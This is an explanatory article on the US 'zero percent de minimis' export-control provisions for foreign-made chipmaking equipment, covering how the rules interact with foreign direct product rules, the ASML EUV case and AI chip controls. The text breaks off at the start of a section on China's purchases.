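# Zero percent de minimis: the US export-control rule for foreign-made chipmaking equipment

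## How US export law counts American content in foreign goods

"Zero percent de minimis" is the informal name for provisions in US export law that can bring a foreign-made chipmaking machine under American control even if its American content is worth almost nothing. The US ordinarily doesn't control a foreign product if American parts account for only a small share of its value. This allowance is called "de minimis", from a Latin legal phrase for matters too small to bother with, and it is zero for the machines these provisions cover. It is unrelated to the "de minimis" exemption in customs law, which lets low-value parcels enter a country duty-free.

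The machines are semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the tools that print, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Some of the most important are made outside the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on China's access to such tools. Yet ASML's machines contain American subsystems, including products from Cymer, a California maker of light sources. How US law counts these parts helps determine whether Washington has authority over a Dutch or Japanese company's sale of a machine to China. The zero percent provisions cover only the machines, while a different rule covers the AI chips they help make.

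### What "subject to the EAR" means

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the agency in charge. It administers US controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and chairs a process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. Every entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the numbers for chipmaking equipment begin with 3B.

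An item is "subject to the EAR" when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. Whether anyone needs a license to ship the item is a separate question, and the answer can depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which defines the boundary of that jurisdiction, explicitly warns against confusing the two. An American-made office chair in Paris is subject to the EAR, but its owner can normally send it to Geneva without applying for a license. The boundary matters because an item outside it never needs a license under the EAR.

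There are four main ways for an item to fall inside it:

- The item is in the United States, even if it is only passing through on its way from one foreign country to another.
- It is of US origin, in which case it stays under the EAR wherever in the world it goes.
- It is foreign-made but contains controlled American content, either above a set percentage or, for some items, in any quantity.
- It is foreign-made and someone produced it with specified American technology or software, or in a plant that itself derives from such technology. This is the foreign direct product (FDP) rule, which does not depend on the share of American parts.

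The percentages matter mainly to foreign manufacturers. Shipping an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", which can require BIS's permission even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

### The ordinary calculation

If a Japanese company wants to ship a machine to China, the company, not BIS, has to calculate the American content and determine whether the machine is subject to the EAR. The company is responsible if it gets the answer wrong.

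The company first finds the export control classification number (ECCN) of each American item built into the machine. It then determines whether that item would need a license if shipped to China on its own, in the form in which the company received it. Items that would need one count as "controlled US-origin content", and the other American items are left out. Because a part that needs a license for China may not need one for Germany, the same machine can have a much higher controlled share for one destination than for another.

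Next comes the valuation. The company values the American parts at their fair market price in the country where it builds the machine, which is usually just what it paid for them. It values the machine at the fair market price where it sells it, usually what the customer pays. If the company and its American supplier are affiliated and trade at artificially low prices, it must use the price that an unrelated customer would pay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis & Direct Product Rules*, an online checklist for exporters, adds that discounts for special customers do not count, and that a company that includes shipping or insurance in the value of the American parts must include them in the value of the machine too. BIS prescribes no particular accounting system, so there is some room for judgment. The percentage itself is simple:

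controlled share = (value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the finished item) × 100

For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made machine stays outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which cover a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. China is under a US arms embargo, which matters for some of the exceptions below, but its general limit is still 25%.

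Under BIS's test, an American part counts only if it is essential to the machine's functioning, sellers customarily include it, and it travels with the machine. American software delivered with the machine can count in the same calculation, but only if it is lightly controlled or not on the control list. The company must assess more tightly controlled software separately.

Two of the exclusions matter a great deal for chipmaking equipment. One concerns know-how. American technology and source code that engineers used only to design or produce the machine are not "incorporated" in it, so they add nothing to the percentage. A machine could owe its whole design to American software and still have a controlled share of zero. (The FDP rule exists for cases of this kind.)

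In the ordinary calculation, a machine bound for China has the same controlled share whoever is buying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of organizations that may need a license to receive even quite ordinary American goods, but parts do not count as controlled content just because the machine is going to a listed chipmaker. BIS's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008), a rule that revised the calculation, explains that the percentage is supposed to show whether the American content is significant in value and sensitive for the country of destination. The buyer's identity becomes relevant only afterwards, if the machine turns out to be subject to the EAR.

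Suppose a company outside the United States charges $10 million for an etching machine, which removes material from a silicon wafer to form the circuit pattern. The machine contains American parts worth $1.8 million, but $0.5 million of those parts could go to China without a license, so only the remaining $1.3 million counts. That is 13% of the machine's price, below the 25% threshold, so under the ordinary calculation the machine is not subject to the EAR. The company can ship it to China without a US license unless another provision applies.

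The company could nearly double the controlled American content, to $2.5 million, and still be within the limit. Charging more for the machine would also give it more room, since the test divides the content by the price, so the test is easiest to pass for very expensive equipment. A $200 American chip on a control board would make up 0.002% of the price, so whether it counts makes no practical difference to the result. If the destination were Iran, the 13% would exceed the 10% limit, and some of the parts that are excluded for China would probably count as well.

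### Where the percentages came from

Before March 1987 the threshold was zero for all foreign products, so any American content made a product subject to the EAR. According to a short history in BIS's 2008 rule, allied governments "strenuously objected" to American claims over goods with only trivial US content, and the objections grew into a major trade dispute. To ease the dispute, the Commerce Department published a rule on March 23, 1987 that set the first thresholds for parts and components. A 1996 rewrite of the regulations introduced the term "de minimis" and extended the system to software and technology.

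Besides diplomacy, the Bureau of Industry and Security worried in its 2008 rule that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American parts if using them brought too heavy a compliance burden. A lower threshold should strengthen that incentive. A manufacturer can stay under a 25% limit while keeping most of its American suppliers, but with a limit of zero it may have to remove every controlled part to avoid the controls.

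Congress added the 25% figure to the Export Administration Act of 1979 in August 1988. The amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code, barred the government from requiring permission, under its national security controls, to reexport American goods built into a foreign product if the controlled content was 25% or less of the product's value. The Secretary of Commerce could lift this protection for supercomputers, an early example of treating some products as too sensitive for any allowance.

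BIS had set a zero percent threshold for several other items before it did so for chipmaking equipment. Foreign encryption technology that incorporates certain American encryption technology is subject to the EAR whatever the proportion. So are some high-performance computers with American processors, if they are bound for particular countries. The broadest case is the "600 series", military items that the government moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) created the first ten of these classifications, for items such as military aircraft, gas turbine engines and their parts. Most 600 series parts have no allowance when the finished product is bound for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, so one American part from a military engine, however cheap, is enough to make the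 product subject to the EAR.

Even before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added chipmaking equipment to the zero-threshold list in 2023 and 2024, a small component could determine whether US export controls applied to a large civilian machine. The BIS *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a summary of the rules as of October 2015, gave no de minimis allowance for a sensor called the QRS11 in the standby instruments of a commercial aircraft.

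By then the statutory limit was gone. The 1979 Act had lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its controls running under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The new law repealed the section with the 25% limit, along with the rest of the old Act except for three sections listed in a note in the U.S. Code. BIS's own regulations now set the 25% figure, and BIS can amend them.

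### The ASML audit

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker. US officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, cited two people who said the Commerce Department had audited the machine's American content. One of them said the American content was below the 25% threshold.

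Reuters put the machine's price at $150 million, so it could contain $37.5 million of controlled American parts, several times the value of the entire etching machine in the example above, and remain outside the EAR. Reuters gave no figure for the actual share, and its account of the audit's result rests on a single unnamed source. That result is consistent with Washington's decision to rely on persuasion next. American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale in June 2019, and when Rutte visited the White House on July 18, he received a classified intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's license had expired unused on June 30. The Dutch government did not renew it, and the machine was never shipped to China. The Netherlands has barred EUV exports to China ever since,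 according to the American Enterprise Institute.

The United States got its way only because an ally agreed. Some officials wanted a tool that did not depend on agreement, and the obvious candidate was a lower threshold for American content. The Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have cut the threshold from 25% to 10%, though only for shipments to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and would have counted non-technical goods as well. In January 2020, the South China Morning Post's *Trump administration said to be moving toward blocking more tech sales* reported that the rule might be published within weeks. Later that month, Reuters' *New U.S. curb on Huawei in limbo amid pushback from Pentagon* reported that the plan had stalled.

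The change would not have helped with the EUV sale anyway if the customer was SMIC. By May it seemed to have been dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule” to Restrict Transfers* linked the retreat to a tweet in which President Trump worried about the harm to American industry. That month BIS left the percentages unchanged and instead widened the FDP rule against Huawei.

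## Which machines have a zero threshold, and when it applies

In October 2023, BIS lowered the threshold for American content to zero for one type of lithography machine. It added two broader provisions for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. All three are paragraphs of § 734.4(a) of the EAR, which lists items with no de minimis level and already included entries for encryption technology and military parts. Their conditions differ, so a machine that isn't covered by one paragraph can still be covered by another.

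### Immersion lithography machines: § 734.4(a)(3)

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines are a generation older than EUV machines. The best of them, called immersion or "ArF-wet" machines, send light through a film of water to print finer lines. A chipmaker that can't buy EUV machines can still make advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing each layer several times.

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, removed the de minimis allowance for some immersion machines. The control list sorts these machines partly by "dedicated chuck overlay", a measure of how precisely a machine lines up one layer with the next. The provision covers machines with an overlay above 1.5 nanometers and up to 2.4 nanometers, such as ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They now fall under ECCN 3B993.f.1.

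The zero threshold applies if the machine will be used to develop or produce advanced logic chips, meaning processors and similar chips made at the "16/14 nanometer" generation or later, or with three-dimensional transistors. The EAR's definition of an advanced-node integrated circuit also includes some memory chips, but those don't trigger the zero threshold. The paragraph doesn't specify a destination or a particular kind of American part, so one controlled component of any kind is enough.

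The only exclusion from the zero threshold is for machines first exported from a country that has that type of machine on its own export control list. According to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, Japan added the equipment to its list on July 23, 2023, and the Netherlands did so on September 9, 2024. These are the countries that matter, because the established makers of immersion machines outside China are the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Nikon.

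Japan's control was already in force when the American rule took effect, so the zero threshold never applied to machines first exported from Japan. It applied to Dutch machines for just under ten months. During that time, a single controlled American part could bring an ASML machine bound for an advanced logic factory in China under the EAR. Once the Dutch control began, the ordinary 25% limit applied again under this paragraph, and the Dutch government could require its own license for the sale.

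BIS was slow to record the change. As of January 6, 2025, the footnote in *De minimis U.S. content* named only Japan. BIS added the Netherlands ten days later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), after companies had asked which countries had such controls. The exclusion depends on the foreign control list, not the footnote, so it presumably covered Dutch machines from September.

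The words "first exported" also matter for used equipment. An old ASML machine that a factory in Taiwan resells to China was still first exported from the Netherlands. On a plain reading, the exclusion covers it, even though Dutch officials may have no authority over the resale. The December 2024 provisions partly fill that gap.

### Advanced equipment bound for China: § 734.4(a)(8)

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created the other two provisions. The rule took effect on December 2, 2024, and companies had until December 31 to comply with these provisions.

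Section 734.4(a)(8) covers ECCN 3B002.c and these parts of 3B001: a.4, c, d, f.1, f.5, f.6, k through n, p.2, p.4 and r. These entries include advanced tools for etching, depositing thin films, lithography and cleaning wafers. In January 2025, BIS added f.6, which covers equipment for improving the resolution or overlay of a DUV lithography machine. Without this control, a chipmaker might be able to buy a less capable machine and upgrade it.

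The zero threshold applies to a machine on this list if it contains a US-origin integrated circuit of a specified kind and is going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. It applies regardless of the buyer's identity or plans, so it covers sales to a university laboratory in Shanghai as well as to SMIC.

The zero threshold does not apply to a machine if the company exporting it is located in a country that is listed in supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the EAR or that has adopted equivalent controls on the same equipment. Neither exclusion is available if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

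When BIS issued the rule, the list included Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. It left out South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel, all of which have factories that make chipmaking equipment. BIS said the listed governments belong to multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and have the legal authority to control the key machines themselves. This doesn't fully explain the list, since South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. A country left off the list can free its exporters from the zero threshold by adopting equivalent controls.

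The headquarters condition prevents a Chinese equipment maker from using a subsidiary in Japan to ship on the same terms as a Japanese company. The location condition depends on where the exporter itself is, so a Japanese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as an exporter in an unlisted country, even though its parent is Japanese.

### Which American parts count

To fall under the December 2024 provisions, (a)(8) and (a)(9), a machine must contain a US-origin integrated circuit specified in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the Commerce Control List, the categories for electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. An American pump or valve doesn't trigger either provision, however expensive it is, though it may count toward the ordinary 25% threshold. A common summary is broader than the regulation and treats any American content as enough. Covington's *US Department of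 Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's guide to the changes, refers to "U.S.-origin items" that have no threshold when built into certain foreign machines, and BIS's preamble mentions American chips "(or other components)".

An American chip that isn't on the control list doesn't trigger them either. The harder case is a listed chip that can go to China without a license. Many ordinary commercial chips fall into this group, under the lightly controlled ECCN 3A991. A control board in an etching machine may well have several of them and no chip that is more tightly controlled.

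There is a good textual argument that license-free chips don't count. Section 734.3(a)(3) brings foreign machines under the EAR when they incorporate "controlled" US-origin commodities, and that word applies both to the percentage test and to the items with no threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 guidelines use the word as in the ordinary calculation, for items that need a license or a license exception for the machine's destination. On this reading, a license-free chip has to be left out before anyone considers (a)(8) or (a)(9).

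The opposing argument, for a broader reading, starts from the wording of the two paragraphs, which identify chips by their place on the control list, not by whether they need a license. BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* treats identifying controlled content as a step in calculating a percentage, and here there is no percentage to calculate. The purpose of the provisions also favors the broader reading. BIS wanted foreign machines with American chips to face the same controls as machines covered by its two new FDP rules for equipment, and those rules can apply because of ordinary chips made abroad. It would be odd if an ordinary chip from an American factory had less effect than one from a factory in Taiwan.

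The passage in which BIS introduced the provisions doesn't settle which reading is right. The text seems to favor the narrower one, because (a)(8) and (a)(9) only remove an allowance, while § 734.3(a)(3) determines what content matters. The broader reading fits BIS's purpose better. A cautious exporter would treat any American chip on the list as enough for the zero threshold to apply.

### The etching machine again

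Suppose the $10 million etching machine now has only one American part, a $40 chip that makes up 0.0004% of the machine's price. Suppose too that the machine is advanced enough to be on the (a)(8) list, and that the chip is on the control list and would itself need a license for China, so the chip counts on either reading.

A South Korean company ships the machine from South Korea to China. South Korea isn't on the list of excluded countries, so unless it has adopted equivalent controls, the threshold is zero. The $40 chip then makes the whole machine subject to the EAR, and the company needs a US license.

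If a Japanese company ships the same machine from Japan, the exclusion applies and the threshold is the ordinary 25%. The machine's controlled share is only 0.0004%, so the American chip doesn't bring it under the EAR. The FDP rule is a separate test, and the company may still need a license from the Japanese government. If the Japanese company has a Chinese parent, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the result is the same as for the shipment from South Korea.

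If the South Korean machine contained a $40 American valve instead of the chip, section 734.4(a)(8) would not apply, and the machine would easily pass the ordinary de minimis test.

### Other equipment for advanced chipmakers: § 734.4(a)(9)

Category 3B of the control list includes much chipmaking equipment that isn't on the (a)(8) list, and much of it is also useful for making older chips. Removing the allowance for every shipment of it to China would have affected a lot of ordinary trade, so BIS limited § 734.4(a)(9) to particular users. As first written, the provision set a zero threshold for this equipment if it contained an American chip of the specified kind and was going to a Footnote 5 entity. In December 2024 BIS gave 16 entities that designation because they supported, or might support, China's production of advanced chips.

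A list of names leaves out any factory that BIS hasn't yet identified, so BIS extended the provision in a rule it published on January 16, 2025. Companies had to comply from January 31. The zero threshold now also applies to equipment bound for any facility in Macau or a D:5 country if the exporter has "knowledge" that the facility will use it to produce advanced-node logic chips or DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Knowledge includes having reason to know. The extension doesn't mention NAND, the memory used for storage, although the EAR's definition of advanced-node chips includes some NAND.

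The same January rule made more DRAM factories count as advanced. In December, BIS had replaced an older test, "18 nanometer half-pitch", with two limits from an industry roadmap: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. BIS then found that these figures came from a theoretical model and did not cover chips that manufacturers were already making at that level. It changed the limits to 0.0026 and 0.20, and added a test based on the number of vertical connections through each chip. BIS was particularly concerned about high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits next to the processor in AI hardware.

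Unlike (a)(8), § 734.4(a)(9) contains no exclusion for allied countries, so a Dutch or Japanese machine that meets its conditions is subject to the EAR. The allied exclusions are instead in the rules on who needs a license, and they depend on where the machine ships from, where the seller has its headquarters and what type of machine it is. They rely partly on Country Group A:5, a group of close US partners that includes Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

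| The machine ships from | The seller or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in | Equipment that needs a US license |
|---|---|---|
| Any country | Macau or a D:5 country | Most of the equipment that (a)(9) covers (only ECCN 3B993 until January 2025) |
| A listed country, such as Japan or the Netherlands | Any other country | None under these rules |
| An unlisted A:5 country, such as South Korea | Any other country | ECCN 3B993, unless the exporting country has equivalent controls |
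| A country outside A:5, such as Taiwan or Singapore | A listed country | ECCN 3B993 |
| A country outside A:5, such as Taiwan or Singapore | Another unlisted country | Most of the equipment that (a)(9) covers |

ECCN 3B993 includes the immersion lithography machines of § 734.4(a)(3), so even after the Dutch control of September 2024, these machines can still require a US license, depending on the country they ship from. ASML needs no US license under these rules to ship one from the Netherlands to a Footnote 5 entity. The Taiwanese factory in the earlier example does need a license to resell its used ASML machine to the same buyer if the machine contains an American chip that counts. A Dutch company that ships such a machine to that buyer from a warehouse in Singapore also needs a license.

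The requirements also cover some transfers within China in which a machine's user or use changes. Moving a machine from a warehouse to the factory that was always going to use it doesn't count as a transfer. When a company needs a license, BIS by default reviews the application case by case if an equivalent foreign machine is available that doesn't need one. A South Korean seller, for example, could cite a Japanese competitor's machine.

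An unlisted subsidiary doesn't currently become a Footnote 5 entity just because its parent is one. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed entities own by 50% or more, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. Even so, if an unlisted subsidiary runs an advanced logic or DRAM factory in China, the January 2025 extension covers equipment for that factory.

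### No equivalent entry for AI chips

Section 734.4(a) has no entry of this kind for AI chips. Its closest provision is the much older one for some high-performance computers. BIS controls foreign-made AI chips mainly through a separate FDP rule for advanced computing.

A recent rule does remove the de minimis allowance for AI chips in one situation, but through a different part of the regulations. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, deals with data centers outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Its new § 744.24 requires a license to ship advanced AI chips when the exporter knows they will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote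 Access* (2026) explains, exporters can't rely on the de minimis provisions in these cases. American chips remain covered even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made product such as a server. The requirement depends on how the chips are used, and it doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers.

The November rule also amended part 734, which contains the equipment provisions. The wording described here was in force on August 17, 2026. BIS's summary of the November changes covers data centers, exports of advanced chips, chip foundries and the repeal of an earlier AI rule. It mentions no change to the thresholds for chipmaking equipment.

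## How the rule works with the foreign direct product rule

A foreign-made chipmaking machine can be subject to the EAR even if it has no American parts. The de minimis test depends on what is inside the machine, while the foreign direct product (FDP) rule depends on what its makers and suppliers used to produce it. In August 2026, BIS's *Part 734*, the part of the EAR that defines US jurisdiction, contained thirteen FDP rules. Some cover particular products, such as satellites and military items. Others cover particular destinations, such as Russia and Iran, or companies with a numbered footnote on the Entity List. A rule applies only if the product falls within the rule's product scope and meets a second condition concerning its destination, its use or the parties to the sale.

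### The choice over Huawei

The wider FDP rule of May 2020 was a better tool against Huawei than the lower de minimis threshold US officials first considered. Huawei designed its own chips but relied on factories abroad, mainly in Taiwan, to make them. A bare chip has few parts of any origin, so even a threshold of zero would probably not have brought it under the EAR. But the factories used American tools, and an FDP rule can cover products made with such tools. A lower threshold would have been more useful against finished products containing American chips, though manufacturers could have escaped it by replacing those chips.

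The current version, § 734.9(e)(1), applies to companies with a "footnote 1" designation, which BIS created for Huawei and its affiliates. BIS specifies that the rule covers wafers "whether finished or unfinished", so a factory can't avoid it by shipping them unfinished.

### Two FDP rules for chipmaking equipment

By December 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying equipment from outside the United States that was made using American technology or relied on components made with it. BIS responded with two new FDP rules, which it issued together with the two broader zero-threshold provisions.

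The SME FDP rule, § 734.9(k), covers the same advanced machines as § 734.4(a)(8). It applies if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. The Footnote 5 FDP rule, § 734.9(e)(3), covers most other chipmaking equipment if a Footnote 5 entity is involved. In January 2025 BIS extended the Footnote 5 rule to the same advanced factories that § 734.4(a)(9) covers.

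Under both rules, a machine falls within the product scope if it meets any one of three tests:

- **It is a direct product of US technology or software.** A Japanese company might build the machine from American technical drawings, for example. The technology or software has to come under particular entries on the control list. For the SME rule there are only two, 3D992 for software and 3E992 for technology.
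- **It comes from a plant that depends on US technology.** The plant is outside the United States, and either the whole plant or a "major component" of it is a direct product of specified American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
- **It contains something made in such a plant.** The part can be a chip, and one is enough.

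The third test reaches furthest. Suppose a company in Singapore uses American technology to build a machine that deposits thin films on wafers. A Taiwanese factory uses that machine to make a simple control chip, and a South Korean company puts the chip in an etching machine for a customer in China. The etching machine is within the product scope of the SME rule, even though neither it nor anything in it has ever been in the United States.

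The Footnote 5 FDP rule also covers more transactions than the zero threshold does. The zero threshold in Section 734.4(a)(9) applies only if the machine is destined for a Footnote 5 entity or an advanced facility. BIS wrote the FDP rule to apply whenever a Footnote 5 entity is a party to the transaction, even as a purchaser or an intermediate recipient. If such an entity buys a machine for delivery to another company's factory, the FDP rule can apply even though the zero threshold might not.

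### Red Flag 26

The seller of a machine rarely knows which tools a supplier used to make each chip on a control board. BIS therefore added a presumption to the "red flags" in its compliance guidance, which are warning signs that an exporter must look into. Under Red Flag 26, BIS presumes that a machine of a relevant type meets the product scope of the applicable FDP rule if it contains at least one chip. The seller must resolve the red flag before going ahead with the sale.

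BIS based the presumption on its assessment of supply-chain data. It found a "significant prevalence" of certain American tools, and of foreign tools derived from American technology, in chip factories, and concluded that any chip had presumably been through at least one qualifying tool. This conclusion goes further than the finding, since a tool can be very common without being in every factory. The presumption is probably right for most of the world's chips, but it is weakest for a factory that has deliberately replaced its American tools, as some Chinese factories are trying to do.

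To rebut the presumption, a seller would have to show that no qualifying tool was used to make any of the chips in the machine. BIS counts assembly, packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, along with wafer processing, so one American testing tool in a packaging plant could be enough to prevent a rebuttal. The red flag also stays unresolved if the seller can't establish how every chip was made.

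BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier confirms that its product would be subject to the EAR if a later sale involved a destination or user covered by an FDP rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS doesn't regard it as the only step in an exporter's due diligence. It is better suited to confirming that a rule applies than to proving that it doesn't. The practical course for most sellers is to assume that any machine containing a chip is within the product scope.

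### Why there is also a zero threshold

BIS probably removed the de minimis allowance to close a gap in the FDP rules. Almost any foreign-made chip is enough for those rules, but their "contains" test covers only parts from plants outside the United States. A chip made entirely in America doesn't meet the test, even if the factory used American tools. Without the zero threshold, a foreign machine whose only chips came from Texas could be free of US controls, while the same machine with Taiwanese chips would be covered.

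BIS didn't give this explanation explicitly, but it fits the agency's aim of controlling foreign machines containing American chips "to the same extent" as machines covered by the two FDP rules.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, because many chips that start out in American factories go to Asia for packaging and testing, which BIS counts as production. A chip from Texas that a Malaysian plant tests on American equipment can therefore meet the "contains" test. The zero threshold is essential only if every chip that matters was produced entirely in the United States. In other cases it may still help with proof, since it is easier to show that a machine contains an American chip than to trace the tools used to make a foreign one.

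The de minimis rule and the FDP rule don't match perfectly. An American chip that isn't on the control list never triggers the zero threshold, but an identical chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools would bring the machine under the FDP rule, because that rule's "contains" test doesn't require the chip to be listed. If the narrower reading of "controlled" content is correct, the same mismatch exists for the many listed chips that can go to China without a license. BIS made the two rules apply to the "same extent" for more sensitive chips, but perhaps not for the ordinary ones that are common in control boards.

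### One machine, four variants

Suppose a company builds an etching machine that is advanced enough for both § 734.4(a)(8) and the SME FDP rule, and sells it to a customer in China. The company designed the machine without American technology, and its factory has no American-derived equipment, so only the chip inside could bring the machine under either rule. In the first variant, the chip was made, packaged and tested in the United States, and would itself need a license for China. The table compares a South Korean company shipping from South Korea, assuming that South Korea has no equivalent controls, with a Japanese company shipping from Japan.

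| Chip in the machine | Rule that can apply | Shipped from South Korea | Shipped from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-made chip | Zero threshold | Subject to the EAR; license needed | Not subject to the EAR |
| Taiwanese chip made on US tools | SME FDP rule | Subject to the EAR; license needed | Subject to the EAR; no license needed under this rule |
| Chinese chip made, packaged and tested without US tools | None, if the seller can resolve Red Flag 26 | Not subject to the EAR | Not subject to the EAR |
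| No chip | None | Not subject to the EAR | Not subject to the EAR |

The last variant is mostly theoretical, because a modern etching machine with no chips would hardly work. The third is possible, but every chip in the machine would have to qualify. A real machine is likely to contain chips from several countries, and then one qualifying chip determines the outcome.

The two results for the Japanese company differ because the allied exclusion works differently in each rule. In § 734.4(a)(8), the exclusion is part of the zero-threshold provision, so the ordinary 25% limit applies instead. For the SME FDP rule, the exclusion is in the license requirements, not in the rule itself, so the machine with the Taiwanese chip stays subject to the EAR even though the Japanese company doesn't need a license under this rule. The company still has to check whether another requirement applies, such as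 one based on the buyer or the intended use.

When BIS introduced the rules, its explanation blurred this distinction by treating machines under § 734.4(a)(8) as subject to the EAR but exempt from the license requirement. The regulation's wording suggests otherwise, and it should carry more weight than the explanation. The discrepancy makes little difference for most machines, since they contain a foreign-made chip that will bring them under the FDP rule anyway.

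### Subsidiaries of listed companies

If the suspended 50% ownership rule takes effect, the Entity List FDP rules will cover many more buyers. BIS didn't explain why it extended the suspension into January 2027, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

The ownership rule would add up the stakes of different owners. If a Footnote 5 entity owned 5% of a Chinese chipmaker and Entity List companies without that designation owned another 45%, the Footnote 5 FDP rule would apply to the chipmaker.

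The effect on the zero threshold is less clear. Section 734.4(a)(9) refers to an entity "with a Footnote 5 designation" and has no ownership provision of its own. BIS also suspended changes to the part of the EAR that contains the Entity List, and those changes might extend the zero threshold to unlisted subsidiaries. If they don't, an unlisted subsidiary's purchase could be covered when the machine contains a Taiwanese chip but not when its only chip is American, unless the machine is for an advanced facility.

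### How US law reaches AI chips

AI chips themselves come under a different rule, the advanced computing FDP rule in § 734.9(h). BIS introduced it in October 2022 because manufacturers outside the United States make many of these chips with American software, technology or tools. The rule covers chips and computers above set performance limits. Since December 2024 it has also covered high-bandwidth memory, as Covington noted.

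A chip or computer of this kind is subject to the EAR if it is a direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that depends on such technology. There is no "contains" test like the one for equipment, and one would add little because a plant that makes advanced chips very likely has American tools. The rule also covers certain technology that Chinese-headquartered companies develop for making chips, such as a design they send to a foreign plant.

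Unlike the equipment rules, § 734.9(h) applies to shipments anywhere in the world. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to create a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in a rule of November 19, 2026. The November rule removed the worldwide license requirement but left the worldwide jurisdiction in place, as Morrison Foerster explained. An AI chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to an ordinary German customer is therefore still subject to the EAR, but it normally doesn't need a license.

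Licenses are now required mainly for particular destinations and uses. Morrison Foerster reported that the rule restored the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to US-headquartered companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. The rule also removed the control-list entry for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The separate FDP rule for model weights depended on that entry, so it no longer covers anything.

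The same rule made another presumption harder to overcome. When chip factories and packaging companies export certain advanced logic chips, BIS presumes that the chips are controlled AI chips for data centers. As with Red Flag 26, a company that disagrees has to produce the evidence. BIS has now cut the number of ways to do this for designers in places that need a license for AI chips.

The new data-center control deals with customers who never take possession of a chip. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule avoids this limit by controlling the supply of chips to the data center. The license requirement applies to "significant" computing power, for which the threshold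 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure. Data centers that were already providing that much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue.

None of this does much to limit the AI chips that China makes for itself. The wording of § 734.9(h) could cover a chip that a Chinese factory makes with American tools, but BIS would struggle to enforce a license requirement on a sale between two companies in China. In explaining the equipment controls, BIS described domestic production as "another means" for China to obtain advanced chips. To limit that production, BIS has to control the machines before they reach China.

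## The dispute over using the rule to limit China's AI chip production

The case for controlling chipmaking machines comes largely from compute governance, the idea that a government can influence who develops advanced AI, and how quickly, by controlling access to computing power. Computing power is easier to control than the other things AI developers need. Anyone can copy software or a research idea, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, and they buy their machines from a handful of suppliers.

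BIS's stated purpose for controlling chipmaking equipment is to limit the computing power that China can make, while controls on chip sales limit what it can buy. Each affects how well the other works. If Chinese developers can't buy the best foreign AI chips, they have more reason to pay for domestic ones, so a ban on sales achieves less if Chinese factories can expand. Timing also matters more for machines, because a lithography machine can print new chips for years if maintained, whereas a shipment of chips provides a fixed amount of computing power.

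### How much China still buys

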